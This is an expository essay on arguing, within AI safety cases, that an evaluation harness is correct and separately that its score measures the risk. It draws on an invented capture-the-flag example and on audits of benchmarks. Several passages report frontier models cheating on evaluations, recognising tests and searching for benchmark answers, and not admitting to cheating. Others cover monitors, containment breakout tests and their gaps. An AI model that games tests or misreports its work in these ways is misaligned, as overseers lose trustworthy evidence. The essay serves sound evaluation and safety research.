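# Arguing separately that an AI evaluation's code is correct and that its score measures the risk, in a safety case

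## Two ways a reassuring test score can mislead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted them. A UK Ministry of Defence definition, which people in the field still quote, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

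The argument distinguishes a safety case from older kinds of safety paperwork. A conventional standard specifies which evidence engineers must produce. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) notes that a safety case must also explain why that evidence is enough. Because this reasoning is written down, reviewers can challenge it.

AI developers and governments became interested in safety cases around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the premise that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, made safety cases a research agenda that year, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards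 safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), with full safety cases as the ideal. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Legislators want something similar. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including missing safety evidence before release and a lack of independent verification of safety claims.

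Some safety engineers object to how the AI field uses safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticize its reliance on tests run at the end of development. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. Part of the difference comes from the technology, though. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, rather than specifying it beforehand. This leaves little design to argue from in an AI safety case, so the argument depends heavily on test scores.

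They matter most in an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to deploy, even without safeguards, because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a control argument (the safeguards would stop the model) and a trustworthiness argument (the model could do harm but consistently will not). The paper called inability the simplest and best understood of these, and judged that developers at the time largely relied on it, whether they said so or not.

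Safety arguments for the strongest models no longer rest on inability. OpenAI now describes sandboxes, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls, which are needed when a model is capable of causing harm. The problem with scores is easiest to see in arguments from inability, but it applies to these safeguards too. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Somebody still has to ask whether the software records a breakout when one happens, and whether the tests resemble the attempts worth worrying about.

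### Writing the argument down

People who write safety cases often draw the argument as a diagram, usually in one of two notations. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* describes how lower goals support a higher one, and a *solution* refers to an item of evidence. The other three elements give background: *context* (information needed to read a claim properly), *assumptions* (statements deliberately left unsupported) and *justifications* (reasons for a choice).

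The standard gives the example of an industrial control system. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy is to go through each identified hazard, which produces the lower goals that one hazard has been eliminated and that another has a probability below one in a million per year. The solution under the second lower goal is a fault-tree analysis, a study of how failures of parts could combine to cause the hazard. The list of hazards is context, and the claim that the list is complete is an assumption. A statement that an industry standard permits this approach would be a justification.

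Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is simpler than GSN. The top statement and the statements about single hazards are *claims*, the hazard-by-hazard reasoning is an *argument*, and the fault-tree analysis is *evidence*. The statement that the hazard list is complete becomes a side-claim, attached to the argument that depends on it. Rushby finds the two notations similar, except that CAE puts more emphasis on justifying each step and GSN puts more on the overall structure.

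The Safety-Critical Systems Club itself warns that neither notation makes an argument true. A diagram looks just as tidy when it contains a false assumption. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer concern, that when people work in a hurry and AI drafts the documents, a case can look coherent even though the people who must decide do not really understand it.

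### The software and the measurement

A *harness* is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the model on them, grades the outcomes and computes the score. Its *specification* is the written description of what it should do, including what counts as solving a task. *Verification* means checking that the harness follows its specification. The *harness claim* is that the harness produced the score its specification defines.

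*Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is how well a measurement captures the property that people take it to measure. For example, if pupils who are still learning English take a mathematics exam written in difficult English, their marks will partly reflect how well they read English, even if the examiners mark every paper perfectly. In a safety case, the *validity claim* is that a score, as defined in the specification, supports the author's conclusion about risk.

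Engineers knew about both problems long before AI. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list ways in which software testing can fail to support a claim. Some are faults in running the tests, such as a broken oracle (the component that decides whether an outcome is correct), testers using the wrong version, or results that get corrupted before analysis. But the list also includes test cases that never captured the safety requirements, and running the tests flawlessly doesn't fix that. Similarly, when Rushby wrote in 2015, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly.

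### An invented evaluation

The following example is invented and loosely modelled on the published cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. A developer wants to release a model and needs to show that it would not give a novice much help in attacking real computer systems. The developer tests the model on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string, somewhere inside a target system. The solver either finds the flag or does not, so a program can grade the tasks.

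Under the specification, a task counts as solved if the model submits the right flag, with or without blank space around it. The developer argues that the model is safe with respect to this risk if it solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks. The harness outputs a score of 6.

**The grader is wrong.** On five further tasks, the model found the right flag but submitted it with a trailing newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. The grader required an exact match with the stored flag, so it marked these tasks as failed. The correct count is 11, not 6, which reverses the conclusion under the developer's own rule. A reader who saw only the score of 6 would have had no reason to suspect the error.

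Some bugs of this kind would not change the conclusion. It would still have held with three wrong rejections, which would have made the true count 9, but it fails with four.

Which claim a fault falls under depends on what the developer wrote in the specification. If the specification had required an exact match, including the newline, the grader would have implemented it correctly, 6 would have been the correct score, and the harness claim would have been true. The mistake would instead have fallen under the validity claim, because the specification would have defined "solved" in a way that let a model find the flag and still fail the task.

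**The tasks are wrong.** Now suppose the grader works, and a person who rereads all 40 transcripts also counts 6. The count is accurate, but the tasks do not measure how much the model helps a novice attack real systems. In each task the model works alone on a small, prepared target that is known to contain a flag. A novice attacking a real company needs other things, such as advice on which of several hundred machines to try first, or help with a published attack that almost works. A model could do poorly on the tasks and still be very good at giving this help.

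The threshold can fail in the same way, since a model might become dangerous at 5 solved tasks rather than 10. Debugging won't reveal this kind of fault, because the harness can work correctly and return a score of 6 on every run.

### What a reader may conclude

Each claim can be true or false regardless of the other, so there are four combinations. For each one, the table shows what a reader could conclude from the reported 6 if they knew whether each claim was true.

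| | The measurement is valid | The measurement is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| **The harness is right** | The model solved 6 tasks, and that supports the conclusion that it is safe. | The model solved 6 of these particular tasks. How much it would help a novice remains unknown. |
| **The harness is wrong** | The reported 6 supports nothing, but a corrected count would be informative. At 11, the argument fails. | The reader knows neither the count nor the risk, and correcting the count would not reveal the risk. |

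The bottom-left case is often easy to repair. If the developer kept the transcripts, someone can fix the grader and rerun it on them.

The bottom-right case is easier to mishandle. A reviewer finds the newline bug, the developer fixes it, the count rises to 11, and everyone concludes that the model is dangerous. That conclusion has no better support than the earlier one, because the tasks still do not measure the risk. If the corrected count had been 7, the relief would have been just as unfounded, and perhaps worse, because people tend to trust a number more after seeing it corrected.

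In the top-right case, the model may still be safe even though the test is not valid, because an invalid measure can give the right answer by luck. If the model really is useless to novices, the developer's conclusion is true and the release goes smoothly, but not because of anything the 40 tasks measured. The reader still has no reason to believe the conclusion, because a dangerous model might have scored below 10 just as easily.

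A little probability makes this exact. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each:

odds of "harmless" after the score = odds before × P(score below 10 | harmless) ÷ P(score below 10 | dangerous)

If the tasks are unrelated to the risk, a harmless model and a dangerous one are equally likely to get a reassuring score, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Someone who put the odds at three to one that the model was harmless should not change them after seeing the score. Real tasks are rarely this uninformative, so the ratio will usually be somewhat above 1, but it is hard to estimate how far above. An uneventful release does not show that the test measured the risk, because a harmless model would have had an uneventful release whatever tasks the developer had chosen.

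A faulty harness can be lucky too. If the grader wrongly rejects two answers and wrongly accepts two others, the total comes out right.

Reviewers have varying degrees of confidence in each claim, rather than the certainty shown in the table. Checking a harness mostly means reading code and regrading transcripts. Testing whether performance on 40 puzzles is informative about real attacks may take experiments with human participants, which Goemans and colleagues describe as expensive and methodologically difficult. A developer can therefore easily end up with plenty of evidence for the first claim and very little for the second. Suppose three outside reviewers have each regraded every transcript and agree that the score is 6, while the only support for the choice of tasks is one expert's opinion that they look realistic. Can strong evidence for the first claim make up for weak evidence for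 the second?

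## Stating and supporting the claim that the harness is correct

People need to agree on which faults count against each claim before they can weigh the two claims against each other. For most faults, it is enough to ask whether the fault would remain if the code matched the specification exactly. Faults that would disappear count against the harness claim, which compares the code with the specification, while those that would remain count against the validity claim, which compares the specified score with the risk.

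By this test, the newline bug in the invented cyber evaluation is a harness fault, and the poor match between its 40 tasks and a real attack is a validity fault.

"Code" has to cover everything the specification describes, including the target machines, the network settings and the version of the model. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of scientific programming tasks, had declared that models worked without access to outside networks, but nineteen set-up scripts had changed the setting to public. Among 5,314 trials, *ScienceIDE* later confirmed 21 successful downloads from outside, 13 of them in trials that counted as solved. This is a harness fault even if the grading program was flawless, because the test that ran did not match the specification.

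Safety engineers make a similar distinction for other kinds of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues recommend arguing separately that evidence is trustworthy (free from flaws) and that it is appropriate for the claim it supports. They expect trustworthiness to be easier to argue, and they want both arguments in the structure so that people writing safety cases attend to each. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) adds that the claim "the tests show the system performs correctly" means nothing until someone has described what "correct" is. In an AI evaluation, that description is the specification.

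### Sorting the hard cases

Some graders accept wrong solutions. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities, one attack works out a database's contents by sending queries that make the database pause whenever a guess is right. The grader checked for this attack by looking in the log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. The flaw overstated performance by 32.5%. It is a fault in the harness if the specification requires a working attack, but if the specification defines success as a SLEEP command in the log, the grader was correct and the fault is one of validity.

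The same reasoning applies when a language model acts as the judge. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) examined MCP-Atlas, whose 500 tasks share one such judge. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by five percent, but it failed values that were four percent off on 100 tasks and passed values that were six percent off on 40. Measured against the written tolerance, these are harness faults. A developer could instead define a correct answer as any answer the judge accepts, which would move all the judge's mistakes to the validity claim. But that specification would not define a single score, because the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it received identical input twice.

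A *scaffold* is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and lets it act step by step. With a poor scaffold, a model may do much less than it is able to. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with another, Claude Code. The standard scaffold worked as specified, so 42% was an accurate score, but it was a poor measure of the model's ability, which is a validity fault. If the scaffold's command tool had returned an error on every call, the fault would have been in the harness.

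Answers can also leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, each with a known fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A grader that accepts a memorized fix is working properly, so this too is a validity fault. It raises the score, which is the safer direction of error in an inability argument. If the specification forbids downloading answers during the test, a model that manages to do so has exposed a fault in the harness, which should have prevented it.

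When a model cheats on an evaluation, the cheating may undermine either the claim that the harness is correct or the claim that its score measures the risk. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it. Both work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government. In at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a model succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. If the specification requires exploiting that vulnerability, the grader should have rejected these solutions. If any crash counts, the grader was right to accept them, but the specification is a poor test of hacking skill.

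Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Perfect code would not prevent this, so it is a validity fault. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, likewise treats such behavior as a threat to external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions). But recognition can also lead to a harness fault. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, that began to recognize the test after processing about 30 million tokens and then searched online for the benchmark's specification. The harness failed if it was supposed to block such pages.

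### When the specification itself is wrong

One SWE-bench Verified task asks the model to make a program read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. The harness correctly applies the benchmark's rule that a task counts as solved if all its tests pass, so this fault belongs under the validity claim.

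Many engineers would reasonably call it a bug. People find such faults by reading failed attempts, just as they find coding errors, and can repair them by editing a file, without running a study with novices. Zhu and colleagues' classification of faults fits this view. They use "outcome validity" to mean that a positive result from the grader shows the agent completed the task. A coding error in the grader and a badly chosen grading rule both violate it.

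For a safety case, though, it is better if the harness claim covers only whether the code matches its specification, because a reviewer needs something fixed to check the code against. If the reviewer can also appeal to what the developer must have meant, nobody can say exactly when the claim is false. A faulty grading rule can still be handled under the validity claim, in a separate step. The developer would argue that the tasks counted as solved are the ones the model really solved, and separately that solving them is evidence about the risk. Much of the evidence that the rule is sound comes from the same work as the evidence for the harness.

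Rerunning an evaluation will not reveal that a grading rule is wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a grader that was deterministic and reproducible but marked correct answers wrong if their wording was missing from its list. Adding equivalent wordings changed 46 trials from wrong to right. The paper qualifies this figure because a change that only adds acceptable answers can never turn a pass into a failure, and each addition could let more wrong answers pass.

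Drawing the line at the specification also lets a developer make the harness claim trivially true by specifying only that "the score is the number of tasks the grader accepts". No grader can violate this, so the claim holds whatever the code does. In the invented evaluation, it would hold even with the newline bug. All the doubts remain, but they now fall under the validity claim, where a reviewer who has just read about a fully verified harness may not look for them.

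A reviewer can test whether the specification is too vague by asking the developer to describe a bug that would make the harness claim false. If there is no such bug, the specification is too vague. It should also be detailed enough for a second programmer to write a harness from it without seeing the first one. For the invented evaluation, that means listing the 40 tasks, the state of each target system, the model version and settings, the available tools and network access, the limits on time and attempts, the rule for accepting a flag, and how to add up the results.

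A specification can also require too much. If it required the score to reflect how much the model would help a novice, every doubt about the score's validity would become a doubt about whether the code is correct, and no software test could resolve it.

### Testing the harness with known answers

The most direct evidence comes from giving the harness answers that the tester already knows to be right or wrong.

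**Reference solutions must pass.** If a task's reference solution fails, the task may be impossible. This is dangerous in an inability argument, because every impossible task counts as something the model could not do. Capture-the-flag tasks break easily. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) lists seven tasks in the InterCode-CTF collection that relied on servers that no longer worked, and two more that required looking at images, which text-only models cannot do. In another collection, one task's configuration lacked the network name of its target.

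Evaluators need to run the reference solutions on their own machines because their own installation may be faulty. When Zhang and colleagues did this for 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, the reference solution failed on 22 tasks and gave no verdict on 10, and one environment could not be built. They excluded all 33. The research group Epoch AI likewise uses only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, replays each reference solution under the strictest policy and tries to write a compliant one when the original fails. This helps distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones.

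Testing each task with one reference solution would not have exposed the newline bug, because the stored flag matches itself exactly. The tester also needs correct answers in other forms the specification permits, such as the flag with a newline after it or a space before it. Testing with these answers would have found the bug before any model was run.

**Empty and wrong answers must fail.** Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In some of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark defined success as leaving the database unchanged.

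Answers that are almost right are a harder test for a grader. Zhang and colleagues took the reference solutions for 146 tasks in a later version, τ²-bench, and removed one step or slightly changed one value. On 33 tasks the grader rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one of these near misses. On those tasks it caught an average of only 53% of the near misses. Language models also have trouble grading near misses. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which asks for figures from scanned financial records, a model judge that was given the answer keys still passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit. The benchmark's own grader is a program that accepts only a narrow range of numbers.

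Sometimes a crude strategy works because the task reveals too many of the answers. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software systems, reports that its early task descriptions contained 58 of the 61 values that the grader secretly checked. A program that only copied text from the descriptions solved the pilot tasks. The paper discards the pilot results and keeps the copying program as a permanent test.

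For the invented evaluation, suitable wrong answers would include an empty message, the right flag with one character changed, a flag from another task, and a paragraph with the right flag in the middle.

**Tests must expose planted faults.** The tests may be too weak, so the tester should break the grader on purpose and see whether any test fails. For τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues deleted a check from the grader and required at least one known answer to expose the deletion. In the invented evaluation, the tester would change a correct grader to demand an exact match. If every test still passed, the tests could not have caught the newline bug.

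*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a similar experiment with whole graders. One broken grader read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code. Another compared the code with the task description but had no reference solution. Both still produced the expected ranking, so a sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that a grader works. Their scores were bunched between 0.90 and 1.00, and only a check on the range of scores rejected them.

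### Transcripts, records and a second harness

Tests with known answers only test for mistakes that somebody anticipated. Reading transcripts of what models did can reveal others, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to read those of failed or unusual runs in particular. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports finding refusals and tool-use faults, either of which can lower a score even when the model is able to do the task. If the harness broke the tool, that is a harness fault. A refusal is usually a validity problem, because the harness correctly recorded that the model did not solve the task.

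CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used AI reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI gave several models a list of known ways to cheat, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, notes that including the intended solutions made the reviewers more reliable.

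AI reviewers can miss things, however. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested against cheating it had already identified by hand. AISI still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. It found attempted cheating in every model it examined, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't work well, since they did not consistently admit to it.

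A transcript is of little use if nobody knows which test produced it. NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the settings and the commit hash (an identifier for the exact version of the code). The company matters because it may serve a degraded form of the model, for example with over-compressed weights or a misconfigured prompt format. A dangerous model could then score low, and the total score would not show why. Comparing a few results with published ones can help catch this.

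Evaluators also have to check that the records describe what actually ran. The task files in *ScienceIDE* did not match the live environment. *FDE-Bench* reports that an early version gave agents access to a connection that controlled the grader's containers. That configuration has been replaced, and the harness now tests the agents' isolation while it runs.

The most demanding check is independent reimplementation. A second programmer writes a grader from the specification alone, and both graders mark the same stored transcripts. Each disagreement points to a bug in one of them or an ambiguity in the specification. In the invented evaluation, a second grader that removed blank space would have disagreed with the original on five tasks. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a misleading specification can cause both programmers to make the same mistake.

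AI can easily write a second grader, but it may not be a good one. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write graders without seeing the official ones, then measured how well the two agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own system, Veritas, scored 0.79 on τ²-bench but 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where its graders accepted 45% of the reference solutions. Claude Code with the same added mechanisms did better on Terminal-Bench, at 0.59, but its graders still accepted only 52% of the reference solutions. When an AI-written grader disagrees with the official one, somebody should read the transcript before changing the score.

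### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the developer of the invented evaluation has put 100 models and model versions through the 40 tasks and stored all 4,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. An auditor picks 300 runs at random, grades them by hand and finds no errors. If the true share of wrong grades is p, the probability of finding none is about

(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

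p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an audit of 300 runs finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, an audit of that size would find no errors less than one time in twenty. When an audit finds no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs audited. Forty runs without an error give a bound of about 7%, and a single error among 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

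The bound applies to the whole pool of runs, not to any one model's score. An error rate of 1% across 4,000 runs would mean 40 wrong grades, and all 40 could belong to the model that scored 6. The auditor should read all 40 of that model's transcripts, starting with the 34 failures, because only a success wrongly graded as a failure can make a dangerous model look safe. Random samples are useful when there are too many runs to read.

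The harness's errors are not independent, so an error rate alone doesn't show how likely they are to change the conclusion. Four wrong rejections would bring the true count to 10 and defeat the developer's argument. If each of the 34 failures had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of four or more wrong rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But the newline bug affects every flag that a model submits in that form, so a model that habitually does this can be wrongly failed on five tasks at once.

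The calculation also assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor notices only four errors in five, the bound rises to about 1.2%. An auditor who grades strictly by the specification will also miss every fault in the specification.

After a repair, the auditor needs a new sample. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) used two faulty graders before settling on a third. It added tests for the old bugs and regraded every stored output it used. It also acknowledges that an earlier audit of 80 items cannot validate the new grader, because the grader was designed using that audit's findings.

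### What audits of real benchmarks have found

An error rate below 1% would be very good by the standards of published benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two AI models judged every transcript, and two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 cases where the models disagreed and 30 where they agreed. The paper concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of these cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One benchmark, WorkArena, had no wrong verdicts among 24, but by the formula above this is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%. The audit covered only failures, so it gives no estimate of wrong passes.

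Three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 of them that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced unnecessary details, and in 18.8%, they checked functions that the description did not request. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems. Because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were perfect, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

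OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. It warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

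Other audits mostly found graders that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found faults in how seven judged outcomes and in the tasks of seven. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhang and colleagues ran correct and incorrect solutions through the official graders of six benchmarks. On 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted an incorrect solution or rejected a correct one. One grader accepted a survival analysis in which random numbers replaced the survival times.

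Lenient scoring makes a model look more capable, so it weakens an inability argument less than rejecting correct answers does. In a containment test, the dangerous error is a breakout that the software fails to record.

The table sorts some of these faults, using each benchmark's own rule for success as the specification.

| Fault | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing passes τ-bench tasks (Zhu and colleagues) | Validity | The grader correctly applied the rule that an unchanged database means success. |
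| Agents can overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests (Zhu and colleagues) | Harness | The rule requires passing the original tests. |
| Website changes broke 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark (Zhu and colleagues) | Harness | The grader could no longer detect the outcomes that count as success. |
| KernelBench tests graphics-chip code with varied numbers but never varied input shapes (Zhu and colleagues) | Depends on the specification | Harness if the code must work for all shapes; validity if it only has to pass these tests. |
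| SWE-bench Verified tests enforce unmentioned details (OpenAI) | Validity | The harness ran the specified tests correctly. |
| Anti-robot checks blocked agents on AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark (Dong and colleagues) | Harness | The test did not provide the web access that the tasks require. |
| The MCP-Atlas judge misapplies a five percent tolerance (Zhang and colleagues) | Harness | The verdicts contradict the written tolerance. |
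| FDE-Bench descriptions revealed the values the grader checked (*FDE-Bench*) | Validity | The harness used the descriptions as written. |

CORE-Bench shows how much these faults can lower a score when combined. Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. The benchmark's makers then marked eight disputed tasks correct by hand and removed one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. Some of the eight had failed because of tiny rounding differences. The makers had set the permitted range for each answer from three runs of their own, which left no margin when all three gave the same number. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions. Both kinds of fault are in the specification, so they belong under validity, as the scaffold does. The removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online, which is a harness fault.

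When the makers built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of these errors were noticeable until stronger agents began solving tasks in correct but unexpected ways. A harness that passed every check with last year's models may therefore still mark a more capable model's correct solutions as wrong, so the developer has to repeat the transcript review on the model in the safety case.

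## Stating and supporting the claim that the score measures the risk

If the harness is sound, the developer of the invented cyber evaluation knows how many of the 40 tasks the model solved. The validity claim has to connect that number to what novices could do with the model. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, on which their models often appear to do well, but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

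### Writing a claim that can fail

A claim such as "the 40 tasks measure cyber capability" is too vague to be wrong. A claim that can fail names the property in question, the people and setting it concerns, the threshold, and the decision that depends on it. For the invented evaluation, it could read:

> If a model solves fewer than 10 of the 40 tasks, a month's access to it with its safeguards switched off raises the share of novices who can break into an ordinary mid-sized company's network by less than 5 percentage points, compared with novices who have a search engine but no language model. An increase that small is acceptable for a public release.

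The property here is the novices' extra success, not the model's own skill at hacking. "Novice" also needs a definition, perhaps someone who can use a command line but has never broken into a computer. Experienced attackers might gain far more from the same model, and a developer who worries about them needs a separate claim.

The comparison group also matters. If each developer compared its new model with the models already on the market, five releases in a row could each add four points and pass, although together they would add twenty.

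Stating the claim this way makes it clear what result would refute it, such as a trial in which novices using a model that scored 9 do ten points better than the comparison group. The developer may never run that trial and still has to defend choosing a month and 5 points, but a reviewer can at least see those choices.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) borrows a framework from political science that helps to locate the weak spots. Its four levels are a loose background concept, a precise version of that concept, a procedure for measuring the precise version, and the resulting measurements. Validity problems arise when one level doesn't match the next, and a common mistake is to go straight from the loose concept to the procedure. In the cyber evaluation, "help with hacking" is the loose concept, the 5-point increase is the precise version,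 the specification is the procedure, and 6 is the measurement. The harness claim covers only the step from the specification to the measurement.

### Where the idea comes from

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 for psychologists who wanted to measure qualities, such as personality traits, that nobody can observe directly. They proposed working out what a theory of the quality predicts about test scores, including what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with, and then testing those predictions.

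Samuel Messick later argued that the many named types of validity are all evidence for a single judgement about whether people are justified in interpreting and using a score in a particular way. On this view no test is valid in itself, so the 40 tasks might be a good way to choose between job applicants even if they are a bad way to decide on a release.

Michael Kane turned this into a procedure much like a safety case. The tester writes out the inferences that lead from a performance to a decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. A typical chain runs from the performance to a score, then to expected results on all tasks of that sort, then to performance outside the test, and finally to the decision. The harness claim covers the inference from performance to score, and the validity claim covers the rest.

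AI researchers have taken up these ideas unevenly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles introducing them, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The first figure reflects a loose standard of evidence, since it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review may also have missed tests that AI companies develop without formal peer review, and many safety cases depend on those tests.

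### Coverage of the steps in the threat

A safety case can support the validity claim by listing the steps an attacker has to take and checking which ones the tasks cover. Suppose security experts list six steps: choosing a target, finding a weakness, exploiting it, gaining fuller control of the machine, moving to other machines, and avoiding detection. They sort the 40 tasks by step and count 14 for finding a weakness, 22 for exploiting one, 4 for gaining fuller control, and none for the other three steps.

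The argument can still hold despite this gap, but the developer has to show that every attack requires exploiting a weakness in software and that novices can't do this without help. If both are true, a model that can't help with this step may be safe however good it is at everything else. But a novice who buys a stolen password, or tricks an employee into revealing one, may never need to exploit such a weakness, and the 22 tasks then test a step that this attacker skips.

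How much a gap between the score and the risk matters depends on the decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that biological risk tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks in making a weapon, and concludes that they do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, because the tests made the risk plausible. Weak evidence of danger can be a good reason to add safeguards, but an inability argument is used to justify doing without them, so the same weakness in the evidence counts against it.

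Even within a step, the tasks may be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. People who write capture-the-flag puzzles for competitions and teaching likewise have reason to make each one self-contained and solvable, which real company networks need not be. The developer could instead define the range of attacks that matter and draw tasks from it at random, but only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used any random sampling.

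The tasks also leave out the novice. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations that Anthropic published on 13 November, warns against relying on single questions. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company gives this warning because people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends instead that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and that the tested model fail if it responds inappropriately at any point. In the cyber evaluation, a simulated beginner could ask confused questions and paste in error messages. None of the 40 tasks shows whether the model can give useful answers to these.

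### Agreement and disagreement with other measures

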